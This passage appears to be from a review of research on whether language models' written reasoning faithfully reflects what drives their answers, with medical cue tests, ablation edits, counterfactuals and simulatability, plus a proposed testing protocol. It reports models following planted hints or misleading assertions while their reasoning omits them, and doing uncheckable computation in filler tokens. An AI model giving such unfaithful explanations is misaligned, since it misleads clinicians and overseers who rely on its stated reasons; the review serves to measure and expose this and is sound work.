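Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested the effect of that last choice by applying three methods to the same 10,276 answers that had changed to a cued option. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a vote by three language models on the cases the search missed. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer.

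| Model | Keyword search | Search plus three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. The methods disagreed most about cues that gave a person's opinion, where the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. In a typical case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes "I also arrive at B". The keyword search counts this as a mention, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for choosing B.

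Young regards both readings as defensible, but the stricter one is closer to faithfulness. All these answers changed when the cue was added, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false in most cases. The looser reading is still useful because a reader who sees the professor mentioned has some warning. Claude Sonnet 4's judgments can also be too lenient. It counted the vague phrase "expected format" as a reference to metadata, and Young had no human labels to check it against. A tester should therefore publish the judge's full instructions, report the range from at least two methods and have people check a sample.

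It also matters which text the judge reads. In a keyword analysis of the same 12 models, Young found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are summaries that leave out most things. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the cue.

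### Misleading cues in medical questions

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, built a medical cue test from 1,804 multiple-choice questions. They used seven kinds of cue:

- a clinical guideline that supposedly supports an option
- a suggestion from the user
- highlighting or special formatting of an option
- information from an ambiguous or unreliable source
- structured data that implies an answer
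- a scoring rule or test setting that favours an option
- a reference to the model's own earlier answer

Each cue came in two versions that pointed to different options. Including the questions without cues, there were about 27,000 prompts, which the researchers gave to seven models. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue, and people checked a subset of its judgements. The open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B scored up to 84% for faithfulness, while GPT-4o scored 20% to 30%. The researchers left o4-mini-high out of this comparison because it often declined to show its reasoning. Average scores were lowest, below 10%, for cues that used structured data or referred to an earlier answer.

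These scores are hard to interpret because the printed formula has the wrong denominator. It divides the answer changes that the model acknowledged by all the questions, including those where the model ignored the cue. A model that followed 10 cues out of 100 and admitted it every time would score 10% instead of 100%. Ji and colleagues report that references to an earlier answer rarely changed the final answer but greatly reduced faithfulness. Under the printed formula, faithfulness would be low simply because the answer rarely changed. But QwQ-32B's score of 84% suggests that they used the usual denominator, the number of cues followed, because under the printed formula the model would have had to follow at least 84% of the cues.

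*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, September 2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence on the same 8,627 questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the wrong option was correct. All three models followed the bare assertion more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after a fabricated claim. An assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. Afolabi and colleagues, whose main experiments are covered in the next section, also found that asserted answers steer medical models.

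They then checked the models' output on 1,153 of the questions for mentions of the misleading sentence. The two open-weight models mentioned it in 81% to 98% of their chains of thought. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5.4's full chain of thought, so readers have only its visible response. Visible responses rarely mentioned an asserted answer.

Linzmayer and Elhadad count mentions over all responses, not only those that followed the cue, but their figures put an upper limit on the acknowledgement rate. Of every 100 GPT-5.4 responses to an asserted answer, 87 didn't mention the assertion, and 61% of those (about 53) chose the asserted option. Even if the remaining 13 all chose it too, the acknowledgement rate would be only 13/66, or about 20%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

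| Model | Visible responses that don't mention the asserted answer | Share of those that chose it | Highest possible acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73% | 88% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 72% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 61% | 20% |

A few of these responses would have chosen that option anyway, so the corrected limits would be slightly higher. They would still be low for text that a doctor might read as the model's reasons.

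By contrast, when a response didn't mention a fabricated claim, the model had usually ignored it. Only 2% of such GPT-5.4 responses chose the wrong option. So a response that doesn't mention outside influence is much less reassuring if the model may have seen someone's opinion about the answer, such as in a referral letter that already names a diagnosis.

### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

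People seldom write "the answer is C" into a real question, so cue tests might exaggerate a problem that is rare in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Exactly one question in each pair should get a yes.

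In one case, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

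Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs.

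A contradiction doesn't prove that the model had settled on "no" and then looked for reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may produce the answer. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, however, the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The lowest rates are also uncertain. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions were still ambiguous, so ambiguity alone could in principle account for a rate well below that.

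The 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its 25% acknowledgement rate measure different things. The 25% is a share of the answers that a known cue had changed, while the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, most of which gave no sign of any hidden influence. The pair test can also detect only influences that lead to contradictory answers. Declining to answer helped keep the rate of unfaithful pairs low. With the short thinking budget, the model gave no clear yes or no at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With the longest budget, that share fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs was slightly higher.

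### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the cue?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out much of what happens in a large network, so it may omit the cue and still describe other parts of the process correctly. They ran cue tests on three small models and found that, for answers that the cue had changed, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention the cue. They then looked for signs that these chains were faithful in other ways.

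First, they applied two other tests. One replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the other retrained the model to forget single steps. In some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the cue test counted as faithful by at least one of them. These tests show only that the text, or some step in it, affects the answer, not that the text gives the main reason.

Next, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains for the same question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance for Google's gemma-3-4b-it was close to 90% with 16 samples. They take the increase with more samples as evidence that the model's reasoning used the cue all along but didn't always mention it. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples whatever causes the mentions. A model that mentioned the cue at random in 13%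 of its chains would also reach 89% after 16 samples, and a doctor normally reads only one explanation. Extra samples had little effect when the cue was in metadata or formatting, which would also happen if the models almost never mentioned those cues.

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a cue has through the text from its direct effect on the answer. Let P(question, reasoning) be the probability of the cued answer given a question and a chain of thought. Then

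direct effect = P(cued question, original reasoning) − P(plain question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(plain question, reasoning written with the cue) − P(plain question, original reasoning)

Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 10% with the plain question and the original reasoning. If the tester swaps in the reasoning written with the cue and the probability rises to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 percentage points. The plain question doesn't contain the cue, so the new reasoning must have caused the increase.

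Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects for all three small models when the cue was a professor's opinion, even though the reasoning never mentioned it. With metadata cues, the direct effect was usually larger, which is closer to rationalisation. Linzmayer and Elhadad did a similar experiment on 40 medical chains of thought that never mentioned a misleading sentence the model had followed. They cut each chain at various points and placed the first part after the question without that sentence. When the misleading sentence gave fabricated evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the chain. When it asserted an answer, this happened about 70% of the way through. However, they had no ordinary chains for comparison, and any chain may commit to an answer near its end.

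A chain of thought that omits the cue can still be part of how the model reaches its answer, but it can also mislead the reader. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a cue led the model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. That step may well have influenced the answer, but a reader would take it for a misunderstanding and not suspect the cue.

Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. That reply is brief given how detailed the evidence is, and their own definition of faithfulness supports a better one, because it allows an explanation to omit minor details but not critical causes. A cue test counts only the cases where the model switched to the cued answer, so the cue was a critical cause in all of them except those where the answer switched by chance. A low acknowledgement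 rate therefore shows that readers can't rely on the written reasoning to reveal that kind of influence, though it doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

(The judge in Zaman and Srivastava's study was also weak. It found only 31% of the mentions that a human annotator found, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their main results held when they repeated two of the tests on chains without any of the cue's words.)

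### What a high rate does not show

Barez and colleagues point out that even when a model acknowledges planted cues at a high rate, its written reasoning may omit other important factors and include steps that didn't influence the answer. A planted cue such as a professor's opinion is also easy to put into words, whereas a shortcut learned from thousands of patient records may not match any sentence the model could cite.

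A model that often acknowledges one kind of cue may not acknowledge another kind as often. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A hospital should therefore choose cues that resemble the information its system will receive in use, such as a previous diagnosis or a colleague's note.

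Training can also raise the rate. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method of fine-tuning models to mention such influences, which cut undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava object that the test cases closely matched the training data, so the improvement may not extend to real influences. A buyer should ask whether the developer trained the model on similar cues, and should test it with new ones.

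*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many recent models answer more accurately when the prompt includes meaningless filler tokens. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The model evidently used the extra tokens for useful computation, but a reader can't check that computation by reading the filler.

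A model can have a high rate and still follow most misleading cues. One model might follow 90 cues out of 100 and mention all 90 in its written reasoning, while another follows 5 and mentions 2. The first has a rate of 100% and the second 40%, but the first gives far more wrong answers. Testers should therefore report how often the model followed the cue as well as how often its reasoning mentioned the cue when it did.

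## Testing written reasoning by changing the evidence or the steps

A cue test shows whether written reasoning mentions an influence that the tester planted, but it reveals little about the reasons the text does give. In an ablation test, the tester examines those reasons by removing or changing a piece of evidence or a reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes.

A tester can change either the question or the written reasoning. Suppose a question describes a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, and a model writes "The stiff neck points to meningitis" before answering "meningitis". The tester can delete the stiff neck from the question and ask again. If the answer changes, the stiff neck probably influenced it, though not necessarily through the written reasoning. The tester can instead keep the question the same, replace the reasoning with "The neck moves freely, which argues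 against meningitis", and let the model answer from there. If the answer changes, the written text can influence it. A model could use the stiff neck but settle on its answer before writing anything, and then only the change to the question would affect the answer.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced tests that edit the reasoning. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a chat model with 175 billion parameters and edited its reasoning in four ways:

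- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced all of the text with dots.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. Continuing from the altered text, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave 24%, so the altered text must have changed the answer.

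The results varied greatly between sets of questions. In the table, a score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and 1 would mean they always did.

| Questions | Cutting the reasoning short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy gained by reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
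| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

On the logic problems, reasoning before answering hardly raised accuracy, yet editing the reasoning often changed the answer. Accuracy can stay level while some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so the change in accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses its reasoning.

Larger models depended on their reasoning less than smaller ones on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer without it. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the choice of words did not carry hidden information. Filler dots did not improve accuracy, although many recent models do benefit from filler, as the previous section described. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, but a model that passes them all may still omit an important influence from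 its written reasoning.

### What the medical studies removed

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had each model write up to five reasoning steps. They report that when they removed one step at a time and asked again, only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer. They take this as evidence that the answers often don't depend on the written steps.

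The prompts in their appendix show that they removed something else. Each step contained a reason and a short quotation from the question. The researchers replaced that quotation with the word "REDACTED" in the question itself, and the model started again without its earlier reasoning. So they edited the question, and the result can't show whether a model used the steps it had written. (Jiang and colleagues also describe the experiment as redacting reasoning steps.)

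Some removals were also incomplete. One question describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the infections.

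*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tests models' explanations by editing the question. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the main clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts.

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect in which a single great vessel replaces the usual two. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what further tests would probably find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome. It cited five concepts:

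| Cited concept | Is it in the printed case? | Did removing it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes, the jaw and palate | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes, the single great vessel | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Only as the answer option | Yes |

Bolla and colleagues count three of the five concepts as causes and give the explanation a score of 0.60. But DiGeorge syndrome is a diagnosis that the model inferred, and hypoparathyroidism is another name for the answer it chose. The case description contains neither, so the researchers couldn't have deleted them from it. If they deleted nothing, the two prompts were identical and the answer changed by chance. If they deleted the answer option, the model had to choose something else. Neither change in the answer would show that the model had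 used the concept. If we count only the three concepts in the case, the score is 1/3.

Explanations that name a diagnosis on the way to an answer are often good, so this problem will come up regularly. Testing an intermediate conclusion requires editing the reasoning, for example by replacing "DiGeorge syndrome" with another diagnosis and letting the model continue.

### Answers that change by chance

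GPT-4o-mini's answer to the newborn question was also unstable. The researchers reworded the case three times without changing its clinical content, and one version produced a different answer. Removing any part of the text might also have changed the answer.

Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times without edits, so their data roughly indicate how often answers change by chance. If a model gives its usual answer in 92% of runs, at least 8% of answers should differ when the question is rerun unedited.

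| Model | Answers that would change on a rerun (at least) | Answers that changed after a removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 17% | 28% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 33% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |

This comparison assumes that the removal tests used the same amount of randomness as the reruns. If they did, chance could explain nearly all the changes in OpenBioLLM's answers but only a small part of those in MedGemma's.

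*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, tested the same models and questions. Adding a sentence about the patient's age, sex and race to each question changed 20.3% of the answers, almost as many as removing a cited concept did. Some of the added sentences turned the case into nonsense. One began by describing a 45-year-old man who "presents with" a 25-year-old woman. The figure therefore overstates how often answers change by chance, but it shows how easily an edit can change these models' answers.

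Chance may also explain the most surprising result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, which is that wrong answers had a higher average faithfulness score (0.398) than right answers (0.212). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models' answers are less stable on the questions they get wrong. A model that is almost guessing between two options will change its answer about half the time after any edit, and the score counts every change as a sign of faithfulness.

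Their other results fit this explanation. The more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its score. For MiniMax's most consistent answers, only about 4% of removals had any effect. But each finding may also really matter more when a question is close, so instability may not be the full explanation. Telling the two apart would require comparing the removals with reruns of the same question.

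Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%, which the researchers interpret as agreement without shared reasoning. But when a single model answered the same question twice, its two lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14%. The low overlap between models may just reflect how much each model varies in the concepts it lists and how it words them.

### A misleading comparison of harm and help

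Afolabi and colleagues report that removing cited evidence improved answers more often than it harmed them. For ChatGPT-5, 5% of removals made a right answer wrong (the damage rate) and 31% made a wrong answer right (the rescue rate). The paper gives the difference, damage minus rescue, as −0.28, though the rounded rates give −0.26. The negative difference seems to show that the model did better without the evidence it had cited.

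The two rates apply to very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5 initially got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so an average removal had these effects:

right answers lost = 92 × 0.05 ≈ 4.6

wrong answers corrected = 8 × 0.31 ≈ 2.5

That is a net loss of about two answers, which agrees with the reported fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The other models show the same pattern:

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
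|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Removals did more harm than good for all three models. The main text reports that Claude's accuracy fell by 1 point, but the full results show a fall from 86% to 78%, which fits the rates. ChatGPT-5's rescue rate is also based on only eight questions, and some of those answers would probably have changed on a rerun with nothing removed.

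### Edits that should not change the answer

Removing a piece of evidence may have no effect because the remaining evidence is enough, as with an X-ray that shows an opacity in both lungs. For example, a model might diagnose a disease whenever at least two of three findings are present. If a patient has all three, removing any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but removing any two changes it. Testing the findings one at a time would therefore make all three appear irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues also note that removing one item at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary item from a redundant one.

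Medical exam questions usually include several clues to the right answer. In the newborn's case, the heart defect may have been enough for GPT-4o-mini to suspect DiGeorge syndrome without the jaw and palate, but the model may still have used the jaw and palate when they were included. This redundancy could also help explain why cited symptoms scored lower (19.2%) than cited anatomy (31.8%), since symptoms often come in groups that suggest the same diagnosis.

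Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger set of tests on 14 models. (This is not the team behind the dermatology experiments.) Some of their edits changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a statement such as "reports fever", or changed a word describing severity. They then checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. They had the reasoning for 11 of the models, which gave 10,615 cases:

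| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

They call the 72.9% the "Chain-Decoupling Rate" and treat it as their main evidence that medical reasoning is largely decorative. In their opening example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it answered acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model wrote about acute mountain sickness again and gave the same answer.

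The model clearly missed the new word, which would be worrying in a clinic, but this isn't evidence of unfaithful reasoning. If the model processed the question as one about acute mountain sickness, then reasoning about acute mountain sickness accurately describes what it did. Neither the written reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit, which would also happen if the answer depended entirely on the written reasoning.

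The unchanged answers are not strong evidence either, because the original answer was still reasonable in most cases, so keeping it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Two clinicians examined 197 edited questions, including some with only an irrelevant sentence added. For 98.5% of them, neither clinician thought the right answer had clearly changed, though this includes questions that one or both found ambiguous. They agreed that the answer was definitely the same for only 60.4%.

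Xu and colleagues argue that a reader might still expect good reasoning to mention the new detail. This argument is reasonable for a negated symptom but weaker for a changed age, which may be irrelevant to the question. Their measurement of mentions seems fairly sound, because a second method, in which a language model judged whether the reasoning used the edit, gave 74.3% instead of 72.9%.

About 85% of the answers that changed did so without the reasoning mentioning the edit (16.6% out of 19.5%). This resembles a failed cue test. But adding a clinically irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, also changed between 17% and 72% of answers in the nine models for which the paper gives this breakdown. Some of the 16.6% may therefore be reactions to any change in wording.

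### Whether the answer follows the text

Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning while leaving the question intact. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant note or swapped two steps. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. Asking for an answer without any reasoning didn't reduce accuracy either, in the nine models where they tried it.

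These edits were mild, and none inserted a false medical statement that pointed to another answer. Changing a number could mean changing the "2" in "Step 2", since the published search pattern matches any number in the text. The model could also reread the original question and reach the same conclusion from it.

The figures for individual answers suggest that the reasoning sometimes did matter. Cutting it short (at a quarter, half or three quarters of its length) changed 17% of answers from Qwen2.5-14B, while inserting an irrelevant note changed 1%. The figures for Med42-8B, a medical model, were 23% and 5%. The difference may be partly because a model with shortened reasoning has more left to write, and so more chances to reach a different answer. But it would still be hard to explain if the reasoning had no effect.

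Xu and colleagues call written reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did. They say decorative reasoning could still help a reader check the answer.

Edited text can also be unlike anything the model would write. A model may correct an inserted error without comment, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the text. The word "REDACTED" in a question may confuse a model or suggest that the missing words are important. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such masking caused little distortion, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

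A change in the answer is also ambiguous, since a model may follow whatever text it receives. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this from real use of the reasoning. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, which answer questions about medical images. Another language model changed one clinical detail in the models' reasoning, such as the presence of a mass, and recorded the answer that the edited text implied. The researchers counted an answer as following the text only if it changed to the implied answer.

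The researchers presented the same edited text either as outside evidence or in place of the model's own reasoning. In the second case, the model only had to give the final answer.

| Answers that followed the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Inserted as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Inserting paraphrases that kept the clinical meaning changed only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, so random variation or awkward wording can't explain these results. The first method alone would suggest that LLaVA-Med's answers mostly don't depend on its written reasoning, while the second alone would suggest that they mostly do.

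The two models deferred to supplied text in different ways. Removing the outside-evidence prompt's instruction to trust the text cut MedGemma's rate of changed answers from 55.9% to 46.9% but had no clear effect on LLaVA-Med. LLaVA-Med changed 38.0% of its answers when the text was labeled "Evidence" but only 18.4% when the same text was labeled "Your own earlier finding". Labeling text as the model's own is therefore a poor substitute for putting it in the right place.

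This is the best designed of the medical tests, because each edit has an expected result and each model has a measured noise level. However, a high score doesn't establish faithfulness. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged about 11 words and often came close to stating the answer, such as by saying that the heart "appears to be enlarged". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, reversing that remark reverses the answer. A model could also reach a conclusion from a scanner marker, write a medical reason to suit it, and then base its answer on that reason. Its answers would closely follow edits to the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the marker.

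Neither model reliably followed edits that swapped left and right, even in its own reasoning. LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of them and MedGemma 47.4%, compared with 86.0% and 74.3% of edits that changed whether a finding was present. The left-right results come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but testers should report such results separately because confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

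### Influences the explanation leaves out

Most of these tests start from what the model wrote. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead test every concept they can identify in a question, whether or not the explanation cites it. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never sex, so removing only the cited concepts would not have revealed the influence of sex.

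Their method compares two numbers for each concept. The first is its effect, which is how much the model's answers change when another language model rewrites the question with a different value for that concept:

effect = average over new values of D_KL(P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | original question))

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero if they are the same. For example, if a model chooses between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an edit changes these to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.51.

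The second number is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. Suppose a question contains three findings with effects of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.02, and the explanations cite them 10%, 90% and 80% of the time. The correlation is −0.98, because the explanations usually cite the two findings with little effect and rarely cite the one with a large effect.

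Matton and colleagues sample several responses to each version of a question and combine information from similar concepts in other questions, which reduces the effect of chance. Rewritten questions are also more natural than questions with words blanked out. On medical questions, they found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the models. Their method still changes one concept at a time, so it can miss the influence of redundant evidence. Their score is also a correlation, which ignores the overall size of the effects, so a model whose answers barely depend on any of the concepts could still score high.

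To test whether models' written reasoning would leave out a hint, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models still chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases where it chose the hinted option (41 of 80), but it was just as likely to choose that option when it didn't mention the hint. Claude never mentioned a correct hint.

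They also asked five doctors and ten lay people to rate the models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors preferred ChatGPT-5, giving it an average of 4.19 out of 5 for completeness, against 2.98 for Gemini. The lay people rated all three models about equally. The doctors rated qualities such as logical consistency, medical accuracy and potential harm, which they could judge without knowing what had produced the answer, although the paper's abstract describes their ratings as assessments of faithfulness. ChatGPT-5 was also one of the two models that almost never disclosed a misleading hint.

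### A better protocol

A tester can avoid many of these problems by running several kinds of edit on the same questions:

1. Ask the unedited question about 20 times and record how often each answer appears.
2. Make harmless edits, such as rewording a sentence, to measure how often any edit at all changes the answer.
3. Remove each cited finding everywhere it appears in the question, then remove the cited findings in pairs and all together. For comparison, remove the same number of findings that the explanation doesn't cite.
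4. Change a finding so that the right answer changes too, and have clinicians agree on the new answer beforehand.
5. Make a matching change in the model's reasoning, in wording the model might use, while leaving the question alone. Insert it as the model's own text and let the model continue.
6. Count how often the answer moves to the expected option, and check whether the new reasoning mentions the change.

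Purkayastha and colleagues give an example of the fourth step. A man weighing 50 kg needs a first dose of the blood thinner heparin, which spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight. The target concentration is 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If the edited question gives his weight as 100 kg, the right dose is 3,000 units, and a model that still answers 1,500 has not used the new weight. Clinicians should write or check such edits, because the models in that study produced a valid one in only 228 of 900 attempts.

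Invented results for one model show why the comparisons matter:

| Edit to the question | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Harmless rewording | 10% |
| One cited finding removed | 15% |
| All cited findings removed | 65% |
| The same number of uncited findings removed | 20% |

Together, the cited findings probably had a large influence, because removing them all changed far more answers than removing other findings did. The 15% alone would suggest that they hardly mattered. If the last two figures were swapped, the explanations would be citing the wrong evidence.

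The fifth step requires control over the text the model continues from. Open-weight models allow this, but some commercial services hide the model's full reasoning. A hospital using such a service can still test which findings influence the answers, but not whether the hidden reasoning does.

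## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers

If an explanation gives a model's real reasons, it should help a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions. Researchers call this property simulatability. A hospital can test it even on a commercial service that hides its full reasoning, because the test needs only answers and explanations.

In this test, a predictor, either a person or another language model, sees one case and the model's answer to it. The predictor then forecasts the model's answer to a changed case, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The forecast should match the model's answer even if that answer is wrong. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) therefore instructs its predictor to forecast the model's behaviour instead of answering the question itself.

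For example, a model is given the case of a man in his forties who has chest pain but normal cholesterol and blood pressure, and it answers "no heart disease". A predictor then has to say what the model would answer if the man were over 60 and everything else were the same. Without an explanation, the predictor has to guess whether age affects the model's answer. If the explanation was "At his age, this kind of pain is rarely heart disease", the predictor will probably expect a different answer. If it was "His cholesterol and blood pressure are normal", the predictor will probably expect the same answer. If the model now answers "heart disease", only the explanation about age helped the predictor, although a cardiologist might have accepted either.

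One correct forecast could be luck, so the tester uses many pairs of cases and calculates

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

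If explanations raise forecast accuracy from 72% to 82%, the gain is 10 points and the normalised gain is 10/28, or about 36%. A normalised gain of 100% means the forecasts are perfect, and a negative one means the explanations made them worse.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this test from forward simulation, in which the predictor forecasts the answer to the same question the explanation is about. In forward simulation, the explanation can give the answer away, a problem described in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022). This is much less likely when the predictor forecasts the answer to a changed case.

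### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to explanations in ordinary prose. In one case they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was factually correct but gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

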